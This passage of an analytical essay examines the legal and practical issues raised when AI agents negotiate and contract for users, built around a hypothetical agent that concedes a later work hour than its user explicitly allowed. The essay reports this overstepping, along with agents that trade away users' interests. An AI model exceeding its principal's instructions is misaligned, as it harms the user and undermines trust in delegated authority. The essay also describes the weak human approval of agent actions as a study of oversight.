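DeMott concludes from such cases that a principal may validly authorise an agent in advance to make every deal on her behalf, but that ratification is ineffective if it is open-ended or does not identify the conduct it covers. So Mara could validly tell her agent in January to make any deals it liked, but she couldn't validly announce in February that she approved whatever it had done. This is surprising, because by February she could have read the deals. Perhaps the reason is that a person who gives a broad mandate knows she is taking a gamble, whereas one who approves past acts claims to be judging them, which she can't do without looking at them.

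### Is ratification really consent?

In *Ratification, Constructive Consent, and the US Supreme Court*, Harris (2024) doubts that ratification is about the principal's own agreement. He asks how a contract can bind someone who stays silent, when contract law normally requires a person to show assent. After studying fifteen Supreme Court cases, he concludes that ratification belongs to the body of law that holds people responsible for what they do through others. He therefore thinks the agent's assent should count as the principal's if the principal knew the material facts and then approved the agent's actions, tried to profit from them, or waited too long to object.

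On this view, if Mara reads all the terms on Friday and puts off answering for a month, a court may hold her to the deal even though she never agreed to it during that month. Her consent is constructive, meaning the law treats her as having consented. Harris sees an advantage in this, since businesses act through groups and can't have everyone sign everything. DeMott puts more weight on consent. She accepts that silence can express it, for example when past dealings with the builder gave Mara reason to know how he would understand her silence. But she describes limits such as deadlines as concessions to fairness that weaken the consent principle.

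The disagreement matters here because we learn more about authorisation from DeMott's version. A court would call either finding "ratification", whether it found that Mara knowingly accepted the deal or only that she waited too long. The first finding is evidence that she made the deal her own, whereas in the second the court has only attributed the deal to her.

### A program cannot be an agent

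All these rules presuppose an agent. Kleinberger (2011) writes in a textbook on agency that an agent can be a human being or an organisation, but that a machine or computer program "cannot be an agent, even when serving an intermediary function". Section 1.01 of the Restatement similarly defines agency as a relationship between persons in which both sides assent, and a comment to section 1.04 classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

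Mara may therefore have nothing to ratify under section 4.03, as on Garcia-Godinez's account. A court could stretch the word "purported" to cover the program, since the messages the builder received were presented as coming on Mara's behalf. But if a program is only an instrument, it is hard to see how it could purport to be anything.

One way out is to treat the software as a tool and Monday's deal as Mara's own act, as if she had mistyped the hour into a form. She would then be bound from Monday, unless the law on mistakes released her. The other is to treat Monday's deal as having no legal effect until she adopts it. Lindley's account of ratification treats the builder's assent as an offer that stays open for a limited time, so adopting the deal on Friday would give her a new contract. The builder would prefer the tool view, which gives him a contract for the Wednesday and Thursday work,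 while Mara would prefer the other because it leaves her free to refuse. Neither view relies much on ratification in the legal sense.

### Contracts that no person has read

American legislators avoided the puzzle by dropping the requirement of a legal agent. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted, calls a program that acts without human review an "electronic agent". Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the terms. According to the drafters' comment, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. Mara had that intention because she meant her software to make a deal, even though she never meant it to concede the hour.

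E-SIGN, a federal statute from 2000, is more cautious. It prevents courts from denying effect to a contract solely because electronic agents helped to form it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", but it does not specify when that is so. UETA also leaves open what happens when a program departs from its instructions, although its drafters generally held the user of a tool responsible for the results. Section 10 of UETA lets a person undo a mistake she made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if the agent gave her no chance to correct it. Mara has the reverse problem, because her own agent made the mistake.

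The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), a template from the United Nations body for trade law, covers this more directly, though it has no force until a country enacts it. Under the template, a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed what the automated system did. The parties may agree on a procedure for attributing a system's actions. If they don't, an action is attributed to the person who used the system to carry it out. Mara would therefore normally be bound by the deal from Monday.

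As an exception, the other side may not rely on an action if the person to whom the law attributes it could not reasonably have expected it, and the other side knew or should have known this. Mara can fairly claim that she couldn't have expected her agent to break an explicit limit. It is harder to show that the builder should have known this. If her agent merely opened with 22:00, he could take that for an ordinary bargaining position, but he had reason to be suspicious if it wrote "my user forbids any work after 22:00" and gave way eleven messages later. He may not have read the messages either, which raises the further question of whether the law treats what his agent received as something he should have known.

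Rules like these make trade easier, since nobody could rely on automated deals if every user could disown them because no human was involved. But the fact that a deal is binding under these rules doesn't prove that anyone consented to it. Section 14 applies even if nobody knew the terms, so a court can enforce the contract without finding out whether Mara knew them.

Mara's choice to use an agent may make it fair for her to bear the loss without making 23:00 her decision. Nobody forced her to use software, and she knew it might make mistakes, so there is some basis for saying that she consented when she chose it. DeMott similarly suggests that a principal who acts through a human agent may be said to accept the consequences the law attaches. But accepting a risk is different from agreeing to what happens. A driver accepts that she will have to pay if she causes a crash, but nobody concludes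 that she agreed to the crash.

### Who should bear an agent's mistakes?

Economics may help if attribution is about who should bear a loss. Eric Rasmusen's *Agency Law and Contract Formation* (2004) uses the least-cost avoider, the person who could have prevented a mistake with the least expense or effort, to explain when an agent's contract binds the principal. With human agents, this person is often the principal, who chose the agent, gave the instructions and can supervise the work. For an unusual deal, it may be the third party, who could have telephoned the principal to check.

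The answer is less clear when the agent is software. Mara chose it and wrote its instructions, but she can't inspect how it weighs them. The builder could easily have messaged her to confirm the hour. The supplier could have made the software check every draft against the user's limits before closing a deal, which would have prevented the same mistake for all its customers. Rasmusen's principle therefore provides a good case for making the supplier pay for systematic failures like this one, even if the builder keeps his contract with Mara. UETA and the model law deal with the contract between Mara and the builder, and leave her to recover from the supplier if she can.

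Kolt (2026) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that agency law still helps identify what can go wrong, even though its usual remedies may fail. He considers a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction leaves open whether the agent may use any platform, when it must ask the user's permission and whether it may delegate work to other agents. Principals manage such problems with human agents through incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt doubts that these will work well on software that acts at great speed and scale and makes decisions nobody can interpret. He calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents more visible and settle who is liable for them.

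Deven Desai and Mark Riedl are more optimistic in *Responsible AI Agents* (2025). They argue that the ways programs already interact can discipline AI agents, perhaps better than legal rules discipline human agents, and that designers can make it easier for users to prevent or correct an agent's actions. They also oppose legal personhood for AI agents because they want humans to remain responsible for what agents do. Mara's deal partly supports both sides. A simple check could have blocked 23:00, as Desai and Riedl would expect, but nobody had built one, and Mara could not tell that it was missing.

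### When the agent spends money

American payment law has its own rules on authority, and they may be the first rules a person encounters when their agent overspends. Suppose Mara's agent also has her debit card. She allows it to spend 200 dollars on soundproof curtains, and it spends 600.

Under Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. A consumer who reports a stolen card within two business days of learning of the theft can lose at most 50 dollars. But if she gives someone access to her account and that person exceeds the authority she gave, she is fully liable under the official commentary until she tells the bank that the person may no longer use the account.

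If an AI agent is like such a person, Mara is liable for the 600 dollars because she gave it the card. If it is a tool, she is still liable because no other person started the transfer. She also benefited from the transfer, since she has the curtains. So she seems to be liable whether or not software can be an agent.

Regulation Z caps a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at 50 dollars, but use by someone with actual, implied or apparent authority does not count as unauthorised. A shop that sees Mara's agent pay with her stored card, from her own account, could argue that she had given the agent at least apparent authority.

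### Amazon v. Perplexity

American judges have rarely had to decide who is responsible for what an AI agent does. The best-known dispute concerns Comet, a web browser from Perplexity. Comet has an optional AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon for its user. After telling Perplexity that the company's AI products were not allowed in its store, Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of the store while the case continued, but an appeals court suspended that order.

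On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, set the order aside. Judge Smith (2026) explained in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* that the Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. Perplexity argued that the Assistant has no intent beyond what the user directs. Amazon replied that the Assistant acts autonomously and that Perplexity should be held responsible because its servers direct the Assistant.

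The court sided with Perplexity. The hacking law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The user therefore accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help. The statute is mainly criminal, so the court read any ambiguity in it against liability. Smith also wanted, in part, to protect users, because Amazon's interpretation might have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity break in.

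Smith limited the decision to the meaning of "access" on the facts before him. He disclaimed any new legal regime for AI agents and left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, such as claims for harm. His reasoning could be extended to bind users to whatever the Assistant buys, which would bind Mara to Monday's deal, but he did not go that far, and no user in the case was trying to get out of a purchase. The decision gives some support to the tool view, but it doesn't settle what happens when the tool acts against the user's instructions.

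Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt and left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). By 1 December she had dismissed part of the amended suit but let Amazon pursue its claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

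Amazon has also begun to rely more on contracts, which the August ruling expressly left it free to do. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Amazon blocked Meta's agent Muse in September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the app. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon's case against agents that act without a person reading the terms now rests partly on conditions that most customers probably accepted without reading.

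## Can permission given in advance cover a deal nobody foresaw?

Mara gave her agent two limits, but a deal about building noise has many more terms. It must also settle whether Sundays count, when the builder pays, what happens if he overruns, and perhaps whether Mara may still complain to the city. She could hardly have listed them all, and any mandate leaves some choices to the agent. The law allows this, but it is hard to tell which choices Mara meant to hand over and which she never thought about.

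The payments news site PYMNTS gives the example of someone who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000. The agent could buy a non-refundable fare, add travel insurance and split the cost across several charges, all within the budget. Setting a budget doesn't mean the traveller has accepted every trip that falls within it.

An agent can fill such gaps by guessing what its user would want, and *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) offers some evidence of how well language models guess. Arbel and Hoffman took real contracts, hid a term the parties had negotiated, and tested how well it could be predicted from the rest. Lay readers were right about half the time, practising lawyers 59 per cent of the time and language models 88 per cent. But the models were right only about 60 per cent of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual. They also had the rest of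 a contract to work from, which is a much better guide than two lines typed on a phone. So an agent could guess correctly for most users and still be wrong about Mara, if she cares more about quiet than they do.

### Mateescu's five conditions

Mateescu (2026), in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, argues that an agent must be reliable and that its relation to the user must also be legitimate. He proposes five conditions for legitimacy: authorisation, bounded scope, intelligible oversight, contestability, and the preservation of practical human capacities.

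Authorisation requires that users can decide which activities they delegate, and can change or withdraw that permission. Accepting a platform's general conditions does not count as authorisation. Mara asked her agent to bargain over noise, but it would have needed separate permission to promise the builder that she would not oppose his permit, even if the supplier's default settings allowed such promises.

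Bounded scope requires clear limits on what the agent may do alone. Mara set two, and her agent broke one. Neither limit restricted the number of nights, so a deal for work until 22:00 on two hundred nights, at 2,000 euros in total, would have satisfied both.

For oversight to be intelligible, Mara must be able to reconstruct what her agent did, under what authority and why, though she need not understand how its software works internally. She would have to find the message in which it gave up the hour and the instruction it relied on. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* warns that another company may control the logs she needs. It adds that a supervisor needs the power and authority to intervene, and a procedure for doing so. If Mara first opens the log on Friday, she may discover Monday's mistake too late to prevent it.

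Contestability means that users can interrupt, revise or refuse what the agent does. Mateescu suggests rollback procedures as one sign of it, though these can only reverse some actions, such as a payment, and not others, such as a night of drilling.

The last condition is about habits. Mateescu worries that people who delegate constantly will lose the ability to supervise. He cites a survey of 666 people that linked frequent use of AI tools to weaker critical thinking. He acknowledges that the survey did not study delegation, and a correlation cannot show which caused which. After fifty automated bargains, Mara may not know what a late night of building work usually costs, so she could not judge whether 2,400 euros is fair. But no single deal could breach this condition, so it is more useful for judging a product than Monday's bargain.

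All five conditions concern only the user and her agent, so a mandate could meet them all and still lead to a deal that keeps the neighbour awake.

### Turning a mandate into a record

The builder cannot see what Mara told her agent. To let him check those instructions, she needs a record of her mandate that his software can read and that nobody can alter without detection. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of technical rules for purchases by AI agents, shows how most parts of such a record could work.

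The record first names Mara and ties the mandate to one particular agent. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the newer version, identifies the agent by including its public key, a code that lets others check whether a signature came from that agent. The record then states its scope, the kind of act that Mara permits. Rida (2025) explains in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?* that the European Union's digital identity wallet could carry a statement that one party may spend up to 100 euros on another's behalf, and a shop could verify that statement online. Mara's mandate might permit her agent only to settle hours and compensation with the builder next door.

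A program must be able to test each limit, so "no work after 22:00" is usable but "keep it reasonably quiet" is not. Developers can add new kinds of limit to AP2 by defining a name, a data format and a method of checking, and someone would have to do this for building hours.

The record also needs an expiry date, which AP2 recommends setting as early as the task allows. Mara should be able to revoke the mandate before then, so the builder's software has to check for a revocation before it closes a deal. An early expiry limits the damage if the software fails to check.

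Mara then signs. Under AP2 she signs on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code with no language model, so the agent can't change what she sees there. Finally, a log records what the agent did with its permission.

If the builder's software compared the finished deal with this record, 23:00 would fail the check and the deal would not close. The comparison would take almost no effort, and nobody would have to guess what Mara wants. But she would not want the builder to see her 2,000-euro minimum, since he might then offer exactly that. AP2 partly solves this by having the agent show each party only the limits that party needs to check. The builder could check the hour while a payment company checked the sum.

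### What the records prove

AP2's original version has two main forms of permission. A shopper who is present signs a cart mandate, which lists the exact goods and price. If she will be absent, she signs an intent mandate, which describes what the agent may buy and includes a "prompt playback" in which the agent restates her request in its own words. The newer version changes the names but keeps the distinction. The user either signs the finished purchase or signs constraints in advance, in which case the agent signs the purchase with its own key.

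A signed cart is good evidence that someone using Mara's device approved those exact terms, though not that she read them. An intent mandate is weaker evidence, because the absent user approves what AP2's *Life of a Transaction* calls "the agent's understanding of their intent", which may be wrong. Suppose the agent restates "no work after 22:00" as "prefers quiet after 22:00", and Mara signs without noticing. The signature is genuine and nobody has altered the record, but the record shows that she permitted something she meant to forbid. According to version 0.2, a verifier can use the constraints to check that a purchase matches the user's intent, but the check only shows that the purchase matches the constraints, which may misstate that intent.

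Mara's bargain would in any case stretch AP2 beyond shopping, the use its designers built it for. Their original roadmap left real-time negotiation between agents to the long term. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a draft internet standard, is stricter. Before an irreversible action, a named person must sign that exact action, and the signature works only once. Under that rule, Mara's agent would have had to come back to her before closing the deal.

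The Legal Context Protocol, which the American Arbitration Association and the company Integra Ledger launched in June 2026, deals with the terms of the transaction. The association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* explains that software computes a digital fingerprint from the exact terms and attaches it to the payment. If the builder later changes 23:00 to 23:30 in his copy, the fingerprint no longer matches. The fingerprint therefore proves which terms applied, but the association acknowledges that it does not make the agreement enforceable.

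*Appendix E* of the draft Legal Context Protocol specification goes further. It says that a fingerprint alone only implies the buyer's consent, but that once the buyer's key has signed the terms, the buyer can no longer deny having consented. That claim is too strong if the agent holds the key. Mara's agent could have signed the 23:00 deal on Monday, and the signature would prove only that the agent accepted it. The appendix concedes that a signature does not settle every question about an agent's authority.

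Kadaboina (2026), in *Anumati*, starts from his disappointment with a system he once built to record exactly which version of a company's terms each customer had accepted. The median customer spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen. He writes that the system precisely proved acceptance, but not whether anyone understood the terms or kept to them.

Unlike most customers, an agent can go through a service's terms clause by clause. Under Kadaboina's model, it must record whether it understands each clause and whether it disputes it. The service then blocks any function that depends on a disputed clause. Before each action, the agent logs the clause it checked, whether it decided to proceed, refuse or escalate, and why. Kadaboina calls this proof of adherence.

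But the clauses come from the service, not from the agent's user. Mara's agent could fully log its compliance with the builder's conditions while ignoring hers. The agent also writes the log itself, and Kadaboina lists this self-attestation as a limitation of the model. The idea might serve Mara better if her mandate were the policy. Her agent would then have to cite the 22:00 limit before conceding 23:00, which would at least make the breach easy to find.

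According to a comparison published by the Legal Context Protocol, Visa's and Mastercard's own schemes verify agents and handle customers' authorisation, spending limits and the scope of delegation, but leave merchants' terms and dispute resolution to others. The protocol's backers have an interest in pointing out that gap, since they offer to fill it. Still, if the comparison is right, the schemes can show that a recognised agent spent an amount its user allowed, but not that the traveller wanted a non-refundable fare. The networks' rules still matter a lot to her, because AP2 leaves the networks to define how merchants may use mandates as evidence when a customer disputes a charge.

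### When should the agent come back and ask?

Suppose Mara values the time it takes to review a deal at 5 euros, her agent makes a mistake in 2 per cent of deals, and she catches half of the mistakes. If a mistake would cost her 500 euros, a review saves her 0.02 × 0.5 × 500 = 5 euros on average, which equals the value of her time. By this calculation, she should review a deal only if a mistake in it could cost her more than 500 euros.

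The threshold depends on the assumptions. If Mara skims and catches one mistake in ten, it rises to 2,500 euros. If the deal is unusual and the agent gets 10 per cent of such deals wrong, it falls to 100 euros, assuming she still catches half. The threshold applies to the cost of a mistake rather than the price of the deal. Mara might reasonably approve a 5,000-euro purchase without checking it if she can return it for free, but a 30-euro monthly subscription that she can't cancel for ten years commits her to 3,600 euros.

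At the price her agent accepted, the ten extra hours of noise were worth 400 euros. That is below the threshold, so by this calculation the agent was right not to ask. But Mara had told it not to sell those hours at all, so the price doesn't measure what they were worth to her.

Some terms can't sensibly be valued in money. If Mara's agent tells the builder about her insomnia to get a better offer, she may gain money and still be furious. The sum also leaves out the neighbour, because it counts only Mara's losses. It treats each user's mistakes separately, although thousands of people may use the same software. If one fault costs 10,000 users 300 euros each, none of them has enough reason to review the deal, yet together they lose 3 million euros.

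The Legal Context Protocol's *Buyer Policy*, also from the draft specification, therefore suggests that an agent should ask a human for reasons besides money, such as a first deal with a new counterparty or an unfamiliar legal system. *Appendix A* gives the example of a company that requires human approval above 10,000 dollars, so its agent has to ask about an annual commitment of 25,000 dollars. Mara's 2,400 euros would fall well below that threshold, but the rule about new counterparties would have required her agent to ask before making the deal, assuming it had never dealt with the builder before.

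These checks run before the agent can sign, and they read only structured fields such as amounts and jurisdictions, not the prose of the terms. This protects users from text planted in a contract to manipulate the agent. But if the deal mentioned 23:00 only in prose, the checks would miss it.

The calculation is most useful for terms Mara never mentioned, and it should not apply to her explicit limits. She had already set a limit of 22:00, so her agent should have refused the extra hour or asked her, however little money was involved.

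### Instructions as evidence of intent

If Mara and the builder end up in court over what "work" means, the judge will look for what the parties intended. Arbel and Hoffman point out that their method of recovering a missing term relies on people having made the contract, because the visible terms then reflect a human bargain and carry information about the missing one. If two agents write the contract, a model may predict the missing term just as well, but the prediction will no longer reflect what any person wanted. Agency law can attribute the deal to Mara, but in their view it cannot establish what a clause meant to someone who never read it.

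Arbel and Hoffman don't claim to have solved the problem, but they suggest that perhaps intent "migrates upstream" to the instructions people give their agents, and the prompt becomes "the new parol evidence". Parol evidence is evidence from outside a written contract, such as earlier letters, and courts restrict its use when the parties meant the document to be final.

Their suggestion would require careful wording from people who write instructions carelessly. The lorries under Mara's window idle until 23:40. If she had told her agent "I need to sleep from eleven at the latest", a court could infer that engines mattered to her as much as drills. If she had typed "no drilling after eleven", the builder could argue that she didn't mind engines. She might have typed either without thinking about lorries. People can be vague with an assistant because they expect it to work out what they mean,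 and they might not expect a judge to examine the exact wording of the same message.

The builder's instructions would matter too, and neither he nor Mara saw the other's. A court that read both might find only that they wanted different things. Also, not everything that steers an agent comes from its user. If the supplier told the software to close deals quickly, that may help explain the extra hour, but it isn't evidence of what Mara wanted.

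A supplier could reduce these problems by testing the instructions before the bargaining starts. The agent might ask Mara, "If he offers more money for an extra hour, should I take it?" Arbel and Hoffman propose something similar for contracts, a "Choice of Model" clause that names the AI model to be used to fill gaps. Both sides can run the model before they sign and see how it would fill each gap. If they then leave a gap, they may both endorse the model's answer, or one of them may dislike it and keep quiet to save the deal. Mara's answer to a direct question would be clearer evidence than her first message or her silence.

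A building company can pay a lawyer to write its agent's instructions with a possible dispute in mind, while Mara may type hers as she cooks dinner. Arbel and Hoffman mention that merger clauses, which declare a written contract to be the whole agreement, might control the use of prompts as evidence. Such a clause could protect Mara from a careless sentence in her prompt, but it could also exclude her best evidence, the instruction "no work after 22:00".

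## Do people know what they are approving?

By Friday Mara has a finished deal on her phone and can accept or refuse it. It may contain a mistake she could find by reading it, such as the 23:00 finish. The sum may also be lower than a better agent would have got, but she can't tell that from the deal, because it doesn't show how much the builder was willing to pay. Researchers have begun to test whether people notice either problem.

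### Project Deal

Anthropic ran Project Deal, a market for employees' belongings, in December 2025. It recruited 69 volunteers from its San Francisco office and gave each a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to bargain. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting the volunteers again. Anthropic says it doesn't think anyone should deploy agents this way in the real world.

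Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, with the same people and belongings. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one of the markets was real, and all its agents used Opus. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later met to hand over the goods. Participants saw the results of all four markets and answered a survey before they learned which one was real. Anthropic did not tell them that it was comparing models.

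Agents running on Opus, the stronger model, got better prices. The same item sold for $2.68 more on average when the seller's agent ran on Opus, and for $2.45 less when the buyer's agent did. Each difference was roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each.

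Participants hardly seemed to notice the difference between Opus and Haiku agents. They rated each deal's fairness from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 meaning fair to both. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Satisfaction, also rated on a seven-point scale, was about a fifth of a point higher with Opus, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other. When Anthropic asked them to rank their results, 17 preferred the Opus agent's and 11 preferred the Haiku agent's.

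### What the ratings can show

The finding about prices is fairly convincing for such a small experiment, because Anthropic assigned the models at random. It did not assign the trades at random, so part of the gap may be due to Opus agents finding better opportunities rather than haggling better, though the cause matters little to a seller who ends up with less money.

The finding that people didn't notice is less secure. By the usual statistical standard, at least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer the Opus results to make chance an unlikely explanation. Even if 70 per cent of all such people preferred them, a sample of 28 would fall short of 20 almost half the time. So we might see a 17 to 11 split whether or not many people can tell the difference.

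The fairness ratings also don't show whether people knew what they were approving. The average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent and $18.63 when both agents were Opus. A buyer could reasonably rate both prices as fair and still wish she had paid the lower one.

The participants may also have been more forgiving than most customers, because they worked for the company that makes the model, had volunteered for the experiment, and were trading small sums with colleagues. But they probably knew more about AI models than most customers, and they could compare four sets of results, while Mara has nothing to compare her one deal with.

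Participants in Project Deal did not approve or refuse deals before they closed, so we can't tell how they would have used a veto. One participant might have welcomed one, because his agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. He could have seen the problem immediately and stopped the purchase, but a seller who got $38 for her bike had no way of knowing that she might have got $65.

Satisfaction with a deal is therefore weak evidence that a person understood it. If Mara is happy with 2,400 euros on Friday, that shows the deal meets her own standards, but not that her agent represented her well. Her consent may still be valid, but the company that supplies her agent can't cite her satisfaction, or that of a million customers like her, as proof that its agents bargain well.

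### Other experiments with negotiating agents

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), published in September, describes a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they like to read, and sent an agent to trade for them. They also ranked ten books themselves, so that Anthropic could check how well each agent knew its user's taste. The agents' rankings matched the users' on 61 per cent of pairs. A typical agent therefore got about 27 of the 45 possible pairs right, compared with 22 or 23 by guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, which is fair, but an agent with this accuracy could still easily choose a book its user didn't want.

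Anthropic found that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about their users, not because they traded badly. This is encouraging for approval, because the user has the missing information. For example, she knows if she has already read the novel her agent is about to get her, and she can say so if asked.

Anthropic also re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model made more difference than the instructions. According to the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, agents told to bargain hard did slightly better, while cooperative ones sometimes took a book their user liked less so that everyone would get something. That may be kind when only a book is at stake, but Mara would want to know if her agent had given up some of her sleep to accommodate the builder.

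Instructions mattered more in a much larger experiment. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent bargained with every other over the sale of a chair, a tenancy and a job offer, in about 120,000 negotiations in total. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, so differences between them came from what people had written. The competitors had several days to test and refine their instructions, whereas the instructions in Project Deal came from a short interview, and telling an agent there to be aggressive had no clear effect on prices.

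Vaccaro and colleagues scored each set of instructions for warmth, meaning friendliness and sympathy towards the other side. Warm agents reached agreement more often. In the tenancy and job negotiations, where both sides could gain by trading concessions, they also earned more points overall. But in negotiations that ended in a deal, they earned fewer points than colder agents.

It is hard to judge an agent by the deals it brings back, because a failed negotiation doesn't produce a deal for anyone to approve. Suppose Mara's agent is warm and her friend's is cold. Each deal Mara sees looks slightly worse than her friend's, so she may decide to switch. But she doesn't see how often the cold agent failed to reach a deal, so reading every deal carefully could easily lead her to choose an agent that serves her worse.

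### Approval as a habit

Mara can discover the 23:00 finish by reading, but she may not read, or may read and assume the software is right. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine produces without checking it properly. Some of the best data on it come from programmers who use AI agents, because their software repeatedly prompts them for permission.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that people who use Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of its requests for permission. That rate alone is weak evidence that they approve without checking. Most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands, and someone who checked each one carefully might also approve nearly all of them.

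The company therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it.

Anthropic published this result to promote auto mode, a program that decides on requests in the user's place and blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, so they had less to lose than someone whose own files were at risk. Real users may well do better than 13.6 per cent, but they would have to do several times better for their approval to be a reliable check.

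Fatigue explains part of the failure. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after fifty or more requests. Fatigue can't explain why they approved more than four in five even early on. Some may have trusted the tool, and others may not have understood what the command would do. Asking less often would help tired people but do little for those who trust the software too much or can't follow what it proposes.

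In this experiment, human approval would have been a poor backstop for software, though people often defend it as one. Auto mode let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers had refused only six of those. Requiring both checks would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

These figures also affect when a review is worth Mara's time. The earlier calculation assumed that she catches half of her agent's mistakes, which made a review worthwhile if a mistake could cost her more than 500 euros. If she catches 13.6 per cent and each review still takes 5 euros' worth of her time, the threshold rises to about 1,840 euros. If she catches only 5 per cent, it rises to 5,000 euros, more than twice what the builder is paying her.

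Many users do not approve each step. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of Claude Code users had switched off the permission checks at some point or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which can change or delete files. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites another Anthropic study, in which new users let the agent approve everything about 20 per cent of the time, and users with 750 sessions did so more than 40 per cent of the time.

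They may still be paying attention. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, which covers the same study, experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, particularly when something looks unusual. They seem to watch the work and step in instead of approving every step. This is sensible for a programmer whose agent works for forty minutes and makes mistakes that can often be reversed, but it's of little use to Mara if two agents settle her evenings in a few seconds while she is at work.

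Agents may also produce more than people can read. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, estimate that even non-technical staff at the company would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. They describe employees responding with "meta-work", such as building tools to keep track of what the agents are doing. If people whose job is to work with these agents can't read all their output, someone who lives next to a building site and has a job to do is unlikely to manage it.

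### Helping people to look

How software asks for approval may affect how closely people look. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 per cent of single requests. This comparison does not isolate the effect of how approval is requested, because people can dislike a plan for many reasons unrelated to danger, while a routine command gives them little to dislike. It still suggests that people push back when they have a view on the question.

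A screen that read "The builder wants to work until 23:00 on ten nights. You said 22:00" would show Mara directly what she had to decide. She would probably tap through six small confirmations without noticing the hour in the fourth. Since a program can check the deal against her limits, Mara could focus on questions that a program can't answer, such as whether ten nights is too many in a month when she has exams.

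Banks have started to build human approval into negotiations between agents. The Business Times' *AI agents in bond market arrive with a stealthy Microsoft trade* describes how agents for Bank of New York Mellon and Microsoft negotiated a price for a US Treasury trade, which humans then approved. The bank's system let both sides confirm that they understood the proposed terms the same way. If Mara and the builder had done this, they might have found out before Friday night that they disagreed about whether waiting lorries count as work. But a bond trade has few terms, and traders have standard words for them. One successful trade also can't show whether the people who approved it would have caught a mistake.

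A supplier could find that out by repeating the experiment with the testers. Every so often, its app would show users a summary containing a term that breaks one of their limits, count how many accept it, and then tell them it was a test. If nine in ten accept, the supplier has good reason to doubt the other approvals it collects. Users would find the tests annoying, and a supplier with bad results would not want to publish them, so a regulator might have to require both the tests and the publication of their results.

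### Don't people sign contracts unread anyway?

Someone could object that this asks too much of Mara. People sign leases, loan agreements and insurance policies without reading them, and few people consider those contracts illegitimate. It's hard to see why her approval of ten nights of drilling should be held to a stricter standard.

The reply is right that approval doesn't require reading everything. A tenant who skips the clause about window boxes has still agreed to rent the flat. It would be odd to require Mara to study every line of a noise agreement just because software wrote it. Human agents also sometimes bargain badly, and their clients often don't notice, so the kind of hidden shortfall seen in Project Deal isn't unique to AI.

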